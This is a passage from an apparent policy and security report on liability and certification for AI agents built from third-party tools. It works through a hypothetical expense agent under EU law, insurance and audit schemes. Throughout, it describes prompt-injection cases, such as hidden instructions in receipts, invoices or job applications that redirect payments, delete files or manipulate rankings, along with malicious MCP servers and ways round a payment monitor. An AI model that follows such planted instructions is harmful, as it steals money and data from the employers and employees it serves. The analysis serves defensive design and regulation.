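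The fix is worth making whenever a deployer's expected loss is above €40, but deployers will protect themselves only when it is above €2,000. Between those amounts, the flaw stays open unless the provider is liable. The 500 deployers could instead pay the provider €40 each, but they would first have to find each other, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

With fewer than ten deployers, however, separate guards would cost less than the fix. A guard may also protect against more than one flaw. A monitor with the payroll rule, for example, stops a theft by an outsider whichever tool let the attacker in. If a €2,000 guard covered flaws in more than 50 tools, and each tool cost €20,000 to fix, equipping all 500 deployers would cost less than fixing every tool. B could probably spend even less by building the monitor once and shipping it in every copy of the agent.

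### Who can prevent the harm, see it and pay for it?

A party that can easily prevent a harm may still be a poor choice to hold liable if it can't see the problem. Liability also has less effect on a party that can't pay, because a company with only €10,000 in the bank would lose the same amount whether the claim was for €10,000 or €1 million.

**Laboratory A** can make its model more resistant to hidden instructions for all its customers at once. It could also notice the same hidden text reaching fifty customers in one morning, if its contracts allow it to look. A large laboratory could easily pay for one customer's stolen expenses.

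Builder B can add a monitor or lower the default payment limit, but it sees little of the agent's work at F. B may also be a small firm that would go bankrupt if an attack hit all its customers in the same week.

**Tool providers** differ greatly in what they know about how their tools are used and in how much they could pay. Only mail company C can repair its server or see who is using stolen tokens there. D's volunteers can repair the receipt reader, but they don't know who runs it and earn nothing from it. Chi estimates in *Every 10th MCP server is one person*, a post on a software vendor's blog, that a single developer maintains roughly 10% of the MCP servers in the public catalogue, without code review. According to the company blog Bloomberry, 81% of the companies that run MCP servers have fewer than 200 employees. Many of these companies could afford a €20,000 fix but perhaps could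 not cover 500 customers' losses.

Deployer F sees the most of the agent's work and can limit what the agent may do. It already bears the loss, since the stolen money is its own. But every other deployer has to repeat any precautions F takes.

**Marketplaces and registries** can remove a malicious package, which protects only people who haven't installed it yet. They can see what people publish and download, but not what a package does once it is installed on a user's machine. Microsoft, which owns the company behind the npm registry, could pay large claims, but the non-profit foundation that runs PyPI probably couldn't.

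Making one of these parties answer for everything would therefore leave some failures with someone who could neither prevent nor notice them.

### If the provider is a volunteer

Suppose instead that the flawed tool is D. The fix still takes €20,000 worth of work, but D is free, so the volunteers can't add €40 to the price. If the law made them liable for the expected €150,000 in losses, their sensible response would be to take D down. That would leave everyone worse off, because the 500 deployers would have to replace D or keep running old copies that nobody repairs.

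B is the next candidate. If all 500 deployers got D as part of B's agent, B could pay someone €20,000 for the fix and charge each customer €40, as a commercial provider would. B could also give the fix to the volunteers so that others benefit.

If the deployers were spread over 25 builders and each builder repaired its own copy, the repairs would cost €500,000 in total. That is half the cost of the deployers' own guards, but 25 times the cost of one shared repair. A foundation could pay for the shared repair by collecting €800 from each builder. Some builders would try to avoid paying, though 25 companies can reach an agreement more easily than 500.

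If the deployers downloaded D themselves, they got it directly from the volunteers, not through a builder. Each deployer can then guard against the flaw, contribute to a repair or stop using D. EU law largely follows this order. It exempts the volunteers and holds a company responsible for their software if the company builds it into its product.

### The AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to AI systems that it classes as "high-risk". According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the 2026 amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU laws regulate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the stand-alone systems.

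The expense agent is probably not high-risk, because repaying a train fare is a much smaller matter than the decisions in the employment category, such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. But if B also sold an agent that reads emailed job applications and ranks the applicants, that agent would be a high-risk system and B would be its "provider", the Act's term for the party with the main duties.

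The European Commission's *Article 15* would then require B's agent to be secure enough for its purpose and as resilient as possible to faults in "the environment in which the system operates", including faults from its interaction with other systems. Where appropriate, B would also have to take measures against inputs designed to mislead the model. An obvious test would be a job application with hidden text telling the model to rank the applicant first.

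Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security but doesn't define it, leaving the Commission to encourage benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article. The duty also covers only B's system. If a thief stole tokens from C's mail server, Article 15 would help an authority assess whether B's agent handled the theft adequately, but not whether C had protected its server.

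The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* deals with suppliers more directly. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies models, tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. B could use the agreement to obtain A's results on hidden instructions and advance notice of changes to the model.

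The duty to make an agreement binds both the supplier and the provider, so a supplier couldn't ignore a provider's request, though it could decline to supply anything for high-risk systems. It could also offer every provider the same thin standard terms, which a small provider would have little power to improve. The EU's AI Office may publish model terms for these contracts, but companies don't have to use them. The article covers information and help, but doesn't decide who pays if the information is wrong.

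D's volunteers don't need such an agreement, because Article 25 exempts tools and components published under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, so a laboratory that gives its model away would still need an agreement with B. Recital 89, which explains the exemption, encourages developers of free tools to publish standard documentation instead.

A deployer can become the provider. Suppose F started using the expense agent's records to score employees' honesty and based promotions on the scores. This new purpose would make the agent high-risk, so F would take over the provider's duties. B would have to hand over technical documentation, tell F about known failure modes and give F access for testing. B can avoid these obligations by clearly stating beforehand that customers may not turn the agent into a high-risk system, and many builders will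 probably add such a clause to their terms.

### Product liability

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act let authorities act against companies, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people who suffer harm claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products, and lawyers had disputed whether it treated software as a product.

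The new Directive expressly covers software, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. B could avoid the Cyber Resilience Act by moving its agent into a browser, but it would still be a manufacturer under the Directive.

#### What an employee could claim

Only natural persons, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property that people use exclusively for work and data that they use for work. According to the recitals, the explanatory text before the Directive's articles, purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't by themselves create liability.

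If F's agent sends €84 to a stranger, the Directive therefore doesn't help F, because F is a company and has lost only money. The employee probably has no claim under the Directive either. However, F normally still owes the employee the €84, because paying a stranger doesn't settle that debt.

Suppose instead that B supplies a phone app for photographing receipts. An attacker hides instructions in a hotel's electronic bill, the model follows them, and the app deletes an employee's family photos. Recovering the photos costs €600. The Directive covers private photos, so the employee could claim the €600, provided there was no free backup.

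#### Components and control

B would be liable for A's model if a defect in the model made B's app defective. Under the Directive, a component is any item or connected digital service that a manufacturer integrates into its product or allows others to connect to it. The manufacturer is liable for defective components within its control, and "control" includes authorising or consenting to the connection. B chose A's model, so the model is within B's control in this sense, even though B can't inspect or change it.

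The position is different if F connects a mailbox of its own choice. A manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands. C's mail service would probably not be a component of B's product unless B presented it as part of the agent. In the recitals' example, a smart television is sold with the promise of a video app, but the user has to download the app from another company's website. The television's maker is still liable for the app, alongside the app's maker.

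This rule gives builders a reason to offer fewer ready-made connections and let customers add more themselves. A builder could face less liability for an agent that allows any MCP server than for one that comes with ten carefully chosen servers, although the ten servers would probably be safer.

#### Joint liability

A is liable too if its model is defective. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the employee can demand the whole €600 from any one of them. B might pay it all and then try to recover a share from A under national law. So the employee doesn't have to work out how A and B should split the liability, or sue a laboratory on another continent.

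A can use the defence that the maker of a component isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the product that contains it. A could argue that any model sometimes follows hidden instructions, and that B should never have let one delete photos without asking the user. If that argument succeeded, B would bear the loss alone, which seems right if a simple confirmation would have prevented the deletion.

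If the fault were in D, the volunteers would owe nothing, and B would be liable for the copy of D in its product. If D belonged to a small software company, the employee could claim from that company as well, but B could agree by contract not to recover its costs from the company. Such an agreement lets small makers sell components to larger ones without risking bankruptcy, and it doesn't reduce what the employee can claim.

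#### Defences and proof

Under the Directive, B can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a criminal planted the instructions if a defect in B's product and the criminal's act together caused the damage. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for instance by not installing an update that would have prevented the loss.

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. B can't use this defence for software, updates or connected services within its control. If A changed its model in March and the new version deleted the photos in April, B would still be liable. B's CE mark wouldn't protect it from the claim, even if the mark stayed valid after the change.

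B is also not liable if the science of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but models' weakness to hidden instructions is too well known for that defence to apply. A security certificate is not a listed defence. It might help B show that its agent was as safe as people could expect, though a court could still find otherwise.

The employee must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order B to hand over relevant evidence, such as its test results, and must presume that the product was defective if B doesn't hand it over. The court must also presume a defect if B broke a mandatory safety rule that protects against this kind of damage. For very complex products, the employee may need to show only that a defect was likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

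#### National laws

The EU Product Liability Directive generally binds companies only through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. With under four months left, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no publicly known progress.

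*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article by an Austrian software developer, reports that the German parliament has since passed its law implementing the Directive, on 8 October, and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government hadn't sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Until Austria has a new law, an Austrian whose photos disappeared would have to rely largely on the old one, which Austrian courts should interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

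The national laws will also differ in places. Finland will hold manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, while Germany will still let manufacturers of most products avoid liability for such defects. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions about complex products.

### Contracts that limit liability

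The Directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person, and member states may not cap that liability by law. This protects the employee whose photos were deleted but not F, whose claim against B for stolen money depends mainly on their contract.

Software contracts often cap what a supplier must pay in damages, commonly at the previous year's fees. If F pays B €5,000 a year and an attacker takes €30,000 with doctored receipts, such a cap would leave F with at least €25,000 of the loss. Courts may refuse to apply a cap to deliberate or very careless conduct, but the rules vary by country. A's contract with B may have a similar cap, and D's licence almost certainly excludes all liability.

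A cap isn't unfair in itself. B can charge less because it carries less risk, and F, which sets the payment limit, has a reason to set it carefully. But B can add a monitor once for all its customers, and a low cap weakens B's reason to do so. A large employer could negotiate a higher cap for losses that a monitor would have prevented, but a small one will usually have to accept B's terms or buy from someone else.

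The table applies these rules to the six parties. The AI Act column assumes that the agent is high-risk, which the ordinary expense agent probably isn't.

| Party | AI Act, if the agent is high-risk | Directive, if the agent destroys private data | Redirected €84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, laboratory | Must have a written agreement with B | Liable if its model is defective | What its contract with B provides |
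| B, agent builder | Has the main duties | Liable, including for parts it chose | What its contract with F provides, often up to a cap |
| C, mail company | Agreement, if it supplies a service for B's agent | Liable if its service is a defective component | What its contract with F provides |
| D, volunteers | Exempt | Exempt, but B answers for its copy | Nothing, under most licences |
| E, payment company | Agreement, if it supplies a service for B's agent | Liable if its service is a defective component | What its contract and payment law provide |
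| F, deployer | Has the main duties if it makes the agent high-risk | Possibly liable if it substantially modifies the agent | Bears the loss first |

### The suit against SolarWinds

In the US, the best-known attempt to hold a software supplier responsible after a supply-chain attack concerned what the company had told investors. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) describes sweeping allegations of fraud and weak controls, based on the company's statements about its security practices and its disclosures after the attack on its Orion software.

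According to *SEC Enforcement* (2025), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, the SEC also made the less usual argument that weak cybersecurity was a failure of internal accounting controls, the checks that companies must have on their assets and books. If the courts had accepted this, the SEC could have policed the security of almost any listed company without showing that the company had misled anyone.

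In July 2024 the court dismissed most of the SEC's SolarWinds case and let only a narrow set of fraud claims about certain security disclosures go ahead, as Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) explains. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped those claims too, and it cannot bring them again. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), describes the dismissal as an exercise of its discretion that doesn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

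No court therefore decided whether the remaining statements were fraudulent. Even if the SEC had won, the customers that installed the malicious updates would have gained little, because the case was about investors. The 2024 ruling still matters to builders that advertise their security. B could face a fraud claim if it were a listed company and falsely told investors that an examiner had certified its entire agent. A fraud claim based only on the agent being insecure would be much harder to bring.

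Industry leaders feared that the suit would discourage security staff from writing down weaknesses, since a regulator could later use those documents against them, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. Companies need honest internal reports to fix problems. The Product Liability Directive could create a similar fear, because courts can order companies to disclose evidence. But it also presumes a defect when a company withholds that evidence, and a company without a record of its tests would find it harder to defend itself.

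### Direct supervision of large suppliers

If B has too little power to question a large supplier, a public authority could do it instead. The EU does this in finance under DORA, which requires banks and insurers to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. The three EU financial supervisors, including the securities markets supervisor ESMA, used these registers to find the suppliers the sector depends on most, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains.

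The European Supervisory Authorities named 19 "critical" technology suppliers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, a law firm's summary, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, along with data-centre operators and telecoms companies. The supervisors considered how important each supplier was to the financial system, how easily customers could replace it and how concentrated the market was, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

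Each critical supplier has a Lead Overseer from one of the three authorities. The overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. It can fine a supplier that withholds information, but it can't force suppliers to follow its recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend their use of the service. This lets a bank's supervisor put pressure on a company that the bank couldn't influence alone.

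If F were a bank, its register would probably include A, C and E. If enough other banks relied on A's model, the supervisors could designate A as critical and ask how it tests the model and warns customers of changes. One authority would then do work that hundreds of banks would otherwise repeat, which fits Calabresi's reasoning. Google and Microsoft already sell access to AI models through their clouds, but the designation alone doesn't show how closely an overseer examines those models.

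Direct supervision is much less useful for small suppliers. DORA applies it only to critical ones (RegTech Analyst, *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*). D's volunteers would never qualify, even if every bank in Europe used their receipt reader through different builders, because the volunteers have no contracts for the banks to register. Yet an attacker could reach hundreds of banks through a small free program just as well as through a large cloud company.

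DORA does not cover employers outside finance. An EU authority could in principle collect registers like DORA's from all companies that use agents, and could supervise the most important laboratories and tool providers. The authority would need staff who understand these systems, and companies would have more paperwork. It could reasonably start with a short list of suppliers that thousands of agents share.

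### Duties for marketplaces

A marketplace could check some of the small suppliers that supervisors miss. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article by a researcher at the security company OX Security, describes a survey of 15,465 MCP servers in five public registries. The researchers found that servers were not reviewed before publication, so anyone could write and list one. OX sells security products, so it has an interest in the problem, but its measurements are specific enough for others to repeat.

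The 15,465 listings pointed to 5,095 different host names, the internet addresses of servers. About 2.3% of these no longer worked. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A new owner would receive requests from every agent that still had the old address. Another 0.45%, or about 23 host names, ran through services that people use to connect a personal computer to the internet, so some public tools probably run from someone's home.

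The survey also found that 15.6% of the host names led to machines outside the US, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. This matters to a company with rules about where its data may go, but it isn't evidence of bad security. A European employer may prefer a server in Germany to one in Virginia.

Marketplaces can prevent the expired-domain problem most cheaply. A marketplace could run a simple program each night to check every address and hide the listings that fail, which would save thousands of deployers from checking separately. A marketplace could have registered all six domains for at most $72 a year. It could also require publishers to prove their identity and warn users when a server changes hands.

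Examining the code is harder. The operator of a remote server can publish harmless code and run something else, so reviewing the published code wouldn't show what the server does. Automated scanners could look for known faults in the programs that users download, but *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) states that the reliability of scanner-based assessments of MCP servers remains unclear. Google began scanning Android apps for malware in 2012, and researchers soon got a malicious app past the scanner.

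Some directories already award verification badges, but a badge may mean only that the publisher controls a certain account. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You* examined 9,695 MCP servers and found that verified servers had nearly as many security issues on average as the others. If a law simply required marketplaces to "verify" servers, they could comply by awarding badges like these, so the law would have to specify the checks and how often to repeat them.

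Marketplaces have few such duties today. The Product Liability Directive can make an online platform liable if an average consumer would think the platform itself was selling the product, but the platform can avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU within a month of a request. These rules cover consumers who buy through the platform, so they would rarely apply to a free registry that B's programmers use. The UK already gives importers and retailers of connected home devices their own duties, and a similar rule for agent tools could at least require a marketplace to know who the publisher is.

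### Objections to paying for other people's parts

Liability could discourage people from writing free software. Both the AI Act and the Directive try to avoid this with exemptions, but the Directive's exemption does not cover commercial activity. Januschewsky, who is about to release his own app, doubts that it would cover a free tool offered for download on his company's website, though he isn't certain. A licence can't limit such a developer's liability to an injured person. Some developers may take their free tools down or move them to a private account. Clear guidance on such cases would help, because the exemption is of little use to developers who can't tell whether it applies.

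Another worry is that only large companies will be able to bear the risk. A builder held responsible for its components will prefer suppliers that can reimburse it, and marketplaces will charge for reviews or drop small publishers. If each review cost €500, a figure invented for illustration, reviewing all 15,465 listings once would cost about €7.7 million, and every new release would need another review. The agreement that lets B waive its claims against a small software maker helps a little, but B then bears that risk itself.

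Concentration can also make attacks worse. If most agents use the same few tools, one stolen key or bad release reaches more companies, as the theft of Drift's tokens showed, although a few large suppliers are easier to supervise. Lawmakers could limit concentration by requiring only cheap checks of small publishers, such as proof of identity, and saving full reviews for tools that many agents use or that can move money.

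Builders object most strongly to paying for harm they couldn't prevent. B doesn't control A's model, but it can often reduce the risk, for instance by making the software ask before it deletes anything. Calabresi's reasoning supports making B pay when it could have reduced the risk, because the threat of a claim gives B a reason to do so.

The reasoning is weaker when B has taken every sensible step and the harm happens anyway, because making B pay then only spreads the loss. A €100,000 claim that might ruin one victim costs each of 500 customers €200 if B adds it to the price. Victims could also spread the loss by buying insurance, although an employee is unlikely to insure family photos against an employer's software. Spreading the loss through B seems fair for injuries and private data, since the person harmed had no part in choosing the model. It is less clearly fair for F's stolen money,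 because F chose to let the agent pay €200 without asking.

A cap on repayments in A's contract can still weaken A's reason to improve its model. If B pays an injured person €50,000 because A's model was defective and can recover only €5,000 from A, then A bears a tenth of the cost, although it is the company that can improve the model. The Directive protects the injured person from such caps but, apart from its rule for small software makers, largely leaves the division of costs between companies to contracts and national law. Lawmakers could bar large component makers from capping these repayments, which would give A more reason to repair its model without giving F or the employee another company to sue.

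## What would a certificate for the whole environment test, and how long would it hold?

An examiner couldn't honestly certify that everything connected to the expense agent is secure, because no examiner could see inside all of it. A narrower claim would be easier to test, such as that the agent can pay only people on employer F's payroll, even if one of its tools is malicious. The certificate would be valid only while the conditions behind that claim held. In tests at the security company Corelight, the software underneath an MCP server changed every two or three days, even though nobody had changed the server's settings.

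### Examining F's installation

Suppose F hires an examiner to test three limits. The agent may pay only into accounts on the payroll list, up to €200 per claim without a manager's approval, and up to €2,000 a day in total. F has added the daily total to limit the damage from many small wrong payments. A reference monitor on F's server enforces all three limits.

The examiner starts with an inventory of tools, credentials and connections. Builder B's software bill of materials and F's settings provide a first list, but both can leave things out. So the examiner also records which addresses the server contacts during a normal week and asks F to explain each one. For each access token, the examiner notes in the inventory what it permits, when it expires and who can cancel it.

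The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents, proposes a similar boundary for banks in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The boundary includes the model version, standing instructions, memory, tools, credentials, spending limits, approval points and relevant outside companies.

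F then writes down what the agent may do. The monitor refuses everything else.

| Action | Permitted | Refused or held |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | The claims mailbox | All other mailboxes |
| Send mail | A reply to the employee who made the claim | Mail to anyone else |
| Read a receipt | Receipt reader D gets one image at a time | Other files, and any network connection |
| Pay | Payroll accounts, within both limits | Larger claims wait for a manager, other accounts are refused |

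The examiner can run the last three months of real claims through this policy to see how many honest ones it would block. If it blocks too many, F's staff will probably loosen it after the examiner leaves.

Next, the examiner has to show that no action can bypass the monitor. This is easiest if only the monitor holds the payment token, because the agent's software then cannot make payments itself. The examiner tries to read the token from the agent's user account, and tries to reach payment company E from every program on the server except the monitor. The examiner also compares E's records with the monitor's log. Each payment that E made in the past month should match one log entry, and a payment without an entry reveals a way around the monitor. The monitor must also check each request separately. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes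 over a scheduling tool and uses permissions that the agent checked only once, at startup.

The examiner then attacks through each tool in turn, controlling everything the tool returns. Mail company C delivers doctored receipts, D returns false text or changes its own description, and E reports an error after it has paid, which might lead the agent to pay again. One payment to an account outside the payroll list would disprove the claim, regardless of the model's reasoning.

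Attacks that only inflate an honest employee's claim are harder to judge, because the monitor lets small overpayments through. If the examiner sends 300 such receipts and none succeeds, the success rate for that kind of attack is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But at a rate of 1%, someone who sends 200 receipts has an 87% chance of at least one success. A clean result would therefore be weak evidence that a patient attacker would fail, and F would have to rely on the daily limit.

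In the last step, a drill, the examiner simulates a compromised supplier by replacing D with a hostile version that searches for the payment token, tries to send files out and misreads amounts. F's staff don't know the day. The examiner measures how long they take to notice, stop the agent, cancel its tokens and go back to a safe version. In its submission, AIUC similarly suggests measuring how long an institution needs to detect, contain and reverse an agent's mistakes. Mittwald took eight days to notice the attacker who had exploited its MCP server. At €2,000 a day, a delay that long could cost F up to €16,000, though the money would be in its own employees' accounts and F could probably recover much of it.

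### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The examiner can combine the many separate results with assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists have used since the 1980s to verify large programs piece by piece. Each part i has a guarantee G<sub>i</sub> that holds if an assumption A<sub>i</sub> holds. The claim about the whole environment follows if the guarantees together imply it and every assumption is either guaranteed by another part or checked. If any assumption fails, the argument no longer establishes the claim.

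The table applies this to the claim that the agent pays only into payroll accounts and within the limits.

| Part | Promise | Condition | Who meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's monitor | It forwards only payments that fit the policy | Nobody has altered its code, the policy or the payroll list | F's server, plus a nightly check |
| F's server | Only the monitor can read the payment token, and only administrators can change the monitor's files | Every other program stays within its restrictions | Nobody yet, in the case of D |
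| E, payment company | It pays only when F's token arrives from F's address | The monitor is the only program at that address that can use the token | F's server |
| A's model | None | None | Not needed |
| C, mail company | None | None | Not needed |

Laboratory A doesn't have to promise anything, because the monitor refuses a bad payment whichever model requested it. Nor does C, because even if a thief inside C sent the agent any number of false receipts, the money would still go only to people on the payroll.

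E's promise matters, but the examiner can test it without access to E's servers. The examiner can copy the token, send a payment request from a different address and see whether E refuses it. F could repeat this test every night with a request for one cent.

The argument fails at D, the volunteers' program, which runs on F's server. If D runs under the same user account as the monitor, it can read the payment token. A malicious release could then send its own request to E from F's address, and E would pay. The claim holds only if D doesn't read or use the token, but the volunteers have never promised this, and the examiner can't make them promise it.

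There are two ways to repair the argument. B could adopt one release of D, review its code and promise that it is harmless, on the condition that F still runs exactly that release. A program can check this by comparing hashes. Alternatively, F could run D in a sandbox that gives it one image, no other files and no network, so the worst D could do is return false text. The sandbox is the better repair because it doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing malicious code, but it adds the condition that the operating system enforces the restrictions. An argument like this always rests on a few conditions that nobody can fully check, and the certificate should list them.

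The sandbox can't support the stronger claim that every payment matches the employee's receipt. That would require D to read receipts correctly, which restrictions on files and networks can't ensure. A second program reading the receipts might catch some mistakes, but both would misread a well-forged receipt. F could have a manager compare a sample of payments with bank or card statements. Without such a check, the certificate should not cover the accuracy of payments.

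A claim that no stranger can read the employees' mail would depend on C's promise, and nothing F installs could replace it. The claim therefore determines which suppliers need examining.

The monitor works correctly only if the payroll list is right, and the list stays right only if something checks each change to it. If each part is guaranteed to work only as long as the other does, both guarantees can hold even when thieves are on the list. The examiner can avoid this circularity by checking the list on the first day and confirming that every later change needs approval from someone in F's payroll office, outside the agent. Then the list is right at the start and after each change.

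This kind of reasoning suits an agent with few connections. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that risks in agent systems often come from interactions between parts, and recommend studying them with System Theoretic Process Analysis. A general office assistant might have hundreds of such interactions, and an examiner could easily omit the condition that matters.

### The AIUC-1 certificate

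Of the existing schemes, AIUC-1 comes closest to this examination. The security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls for agents. He says an auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC attacks the agent and repeats the technical tests every quarter. The attacks come from a library of over 5,000 scenarios, which include hidden instructions and misuse of tools. Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, points out in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that many scenarios are variations on the same technique.

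Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a company whose own agent holds the certificate, says that certification takes roughly four to ten weeks and lasts 12 months, provided that technical tests take place at least every three months. AIUC's submission gives an example similar to the expense agent, an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The examiner checks which tools the agent can use, its transaction limits and the records of its calls, then tries to make it exceed those limits. The customer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

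The main gap is scope, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to certify. B could submit its agent with a test mailbox and its own copy of D, and the certificate would be accurate without covering F's server, payroll list or €2,000 limit. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, lists "vendor due diligence" among the controls, but auditing B's checks on a supplier isn't the same as auditing the supplier. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

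### Insurance and the conflict of interest

AIUC also offers insurance for agents, and its founders expect insurance to make certification stricter. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, whose host has invested in AIUC, they cite the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin started in Philadelphia in 1752. It had to pay when houses burned down, so it wrote rules for safer building and inspected homes. An insurer of agents would likewise lose money if its standard were too lax, and lose customers if it were too strict. Insurers have little data on what agents' mistakes cost, so AIUC uses the results of its attacks to help set prices.

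AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars. Critics question whether AIUC is independent enough, because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor also chooses its auditor, so auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient.

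The founders reply that AIUC would bear losses on certified agents directly. But Mindgard reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies for a commission, while a licensed partner, such as Beazley, issues them and pays the claims. AIUC's commission may fall if claims are high, but the partner has much more to lose. The partner would therefore be a better judge of whether the tests are strict enough, and it could insist on a second tester.

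LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related argument for requiring companies that develop advanced AI to carry liability insurance, because insurers would then risk their own capital on each assessment. This supports the founders' general idea, but the argument is stronger for companies that pay claims than for those that earn commissions. One improvement would be for several competing insurers to fund a shared testing body that earns nothing from selling policies.

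It is becoming harder for companies to assume that their insurance covers AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to help a US market for AI insurance develop. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurer now sells small firms a separate policy for agents, as exclusions spread in standard policies. If F's ordinary policy excluded the agent's mistakes, F would have to answer a specialist insurer's questions about the agent, which could serve as a modest examination.

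Insurers also face the risk of many losses on the same day. They can predict house fires fairly well because most fires are unrelated, but B's 500 customers all run the same software. An attack that used up every customer's €2,000 limit at once would cause losses of €1 million a day. AIUC recommends that financial institutions and authorities track how many organisations share a model, platform or data source.

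### Standards, guidance and behaviour certificates

NIST works on requirements that others can examine. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. One covers single agents and another covers several agents working together. In February 2026 CAISI, the NIST centre that helped analyse Gray Swan's competition, started an agent standards initiative that includes research on security and identity. If F were a federal agency, its assessors could test the expense agent against an overlay, but they couldn't test the controls of A and E, which would remain separate systems. For a private employer the overlays are voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify installations.

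The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems from design to end of life, including supply-chain security, testing and monitoring. It applies to developers and operators of AI systems, so it could give B and F a common checklist. But D's volunteers could ignore it, and a company could meet the baseline without showing that a particular agent can't pay a stranger.

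The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners covers more of the agent's environment. It recommends approving specific tools and versions, verifying them regularly, and automatically cutting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. It also recommends that agents prove cryptographically that they run the expected code. Such a proof wouldn't have exposed postmark-mcp, because the version that copied everyone's mail was the developer's own release. The guidance is advice, and nobody checks whether companies follow it.

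*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a behaviour certificate, a file that states what an agent may do and that software enforces while the agent runs. The file might let an agent read certain folders and run only approved commands. The developer can issue it, or the company that uses the agent can sign its own, so it is closer to a supplier's declaration than to a certificate.

In one of their examples, an agent reads an invoice in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to replace a supplier's bank account number. Their certificate makes the agent read-only, so it can't schedule a payment. This would stop the doctored receipt, but it would also remove the feature that F bought. F would need a finer rule, such as the payroll list. The framework's other defences rely on instructions to the model. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks through images or other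 non-text inputs could bypass these defences, which is a serious gap for an agent that reads photographed receipts. They also warn that a badly written certificate can create a false sense of security.

| Scheme | Who checks | What lies outside its scope |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An auditor chosen by the vendor, and AIUC | Tools and settings that the vendor leaves out, including F's own |
| NIST overlays | Federal assessors, or whoever adopts them | Separately run systems, such as A's and E's |
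| ETSI EN 304 223 | Whoever uses it as a checklist | Suppliers that don't adopt it, and the permissions of one installation |
| Joint government guidance | Nobody | Formal examination of any kind |
| Behaviour certificates | Software, while the agent runs | Mistakes in the declaration, and what a remote tool does after a call |

### Fifteen versions of a fixed server

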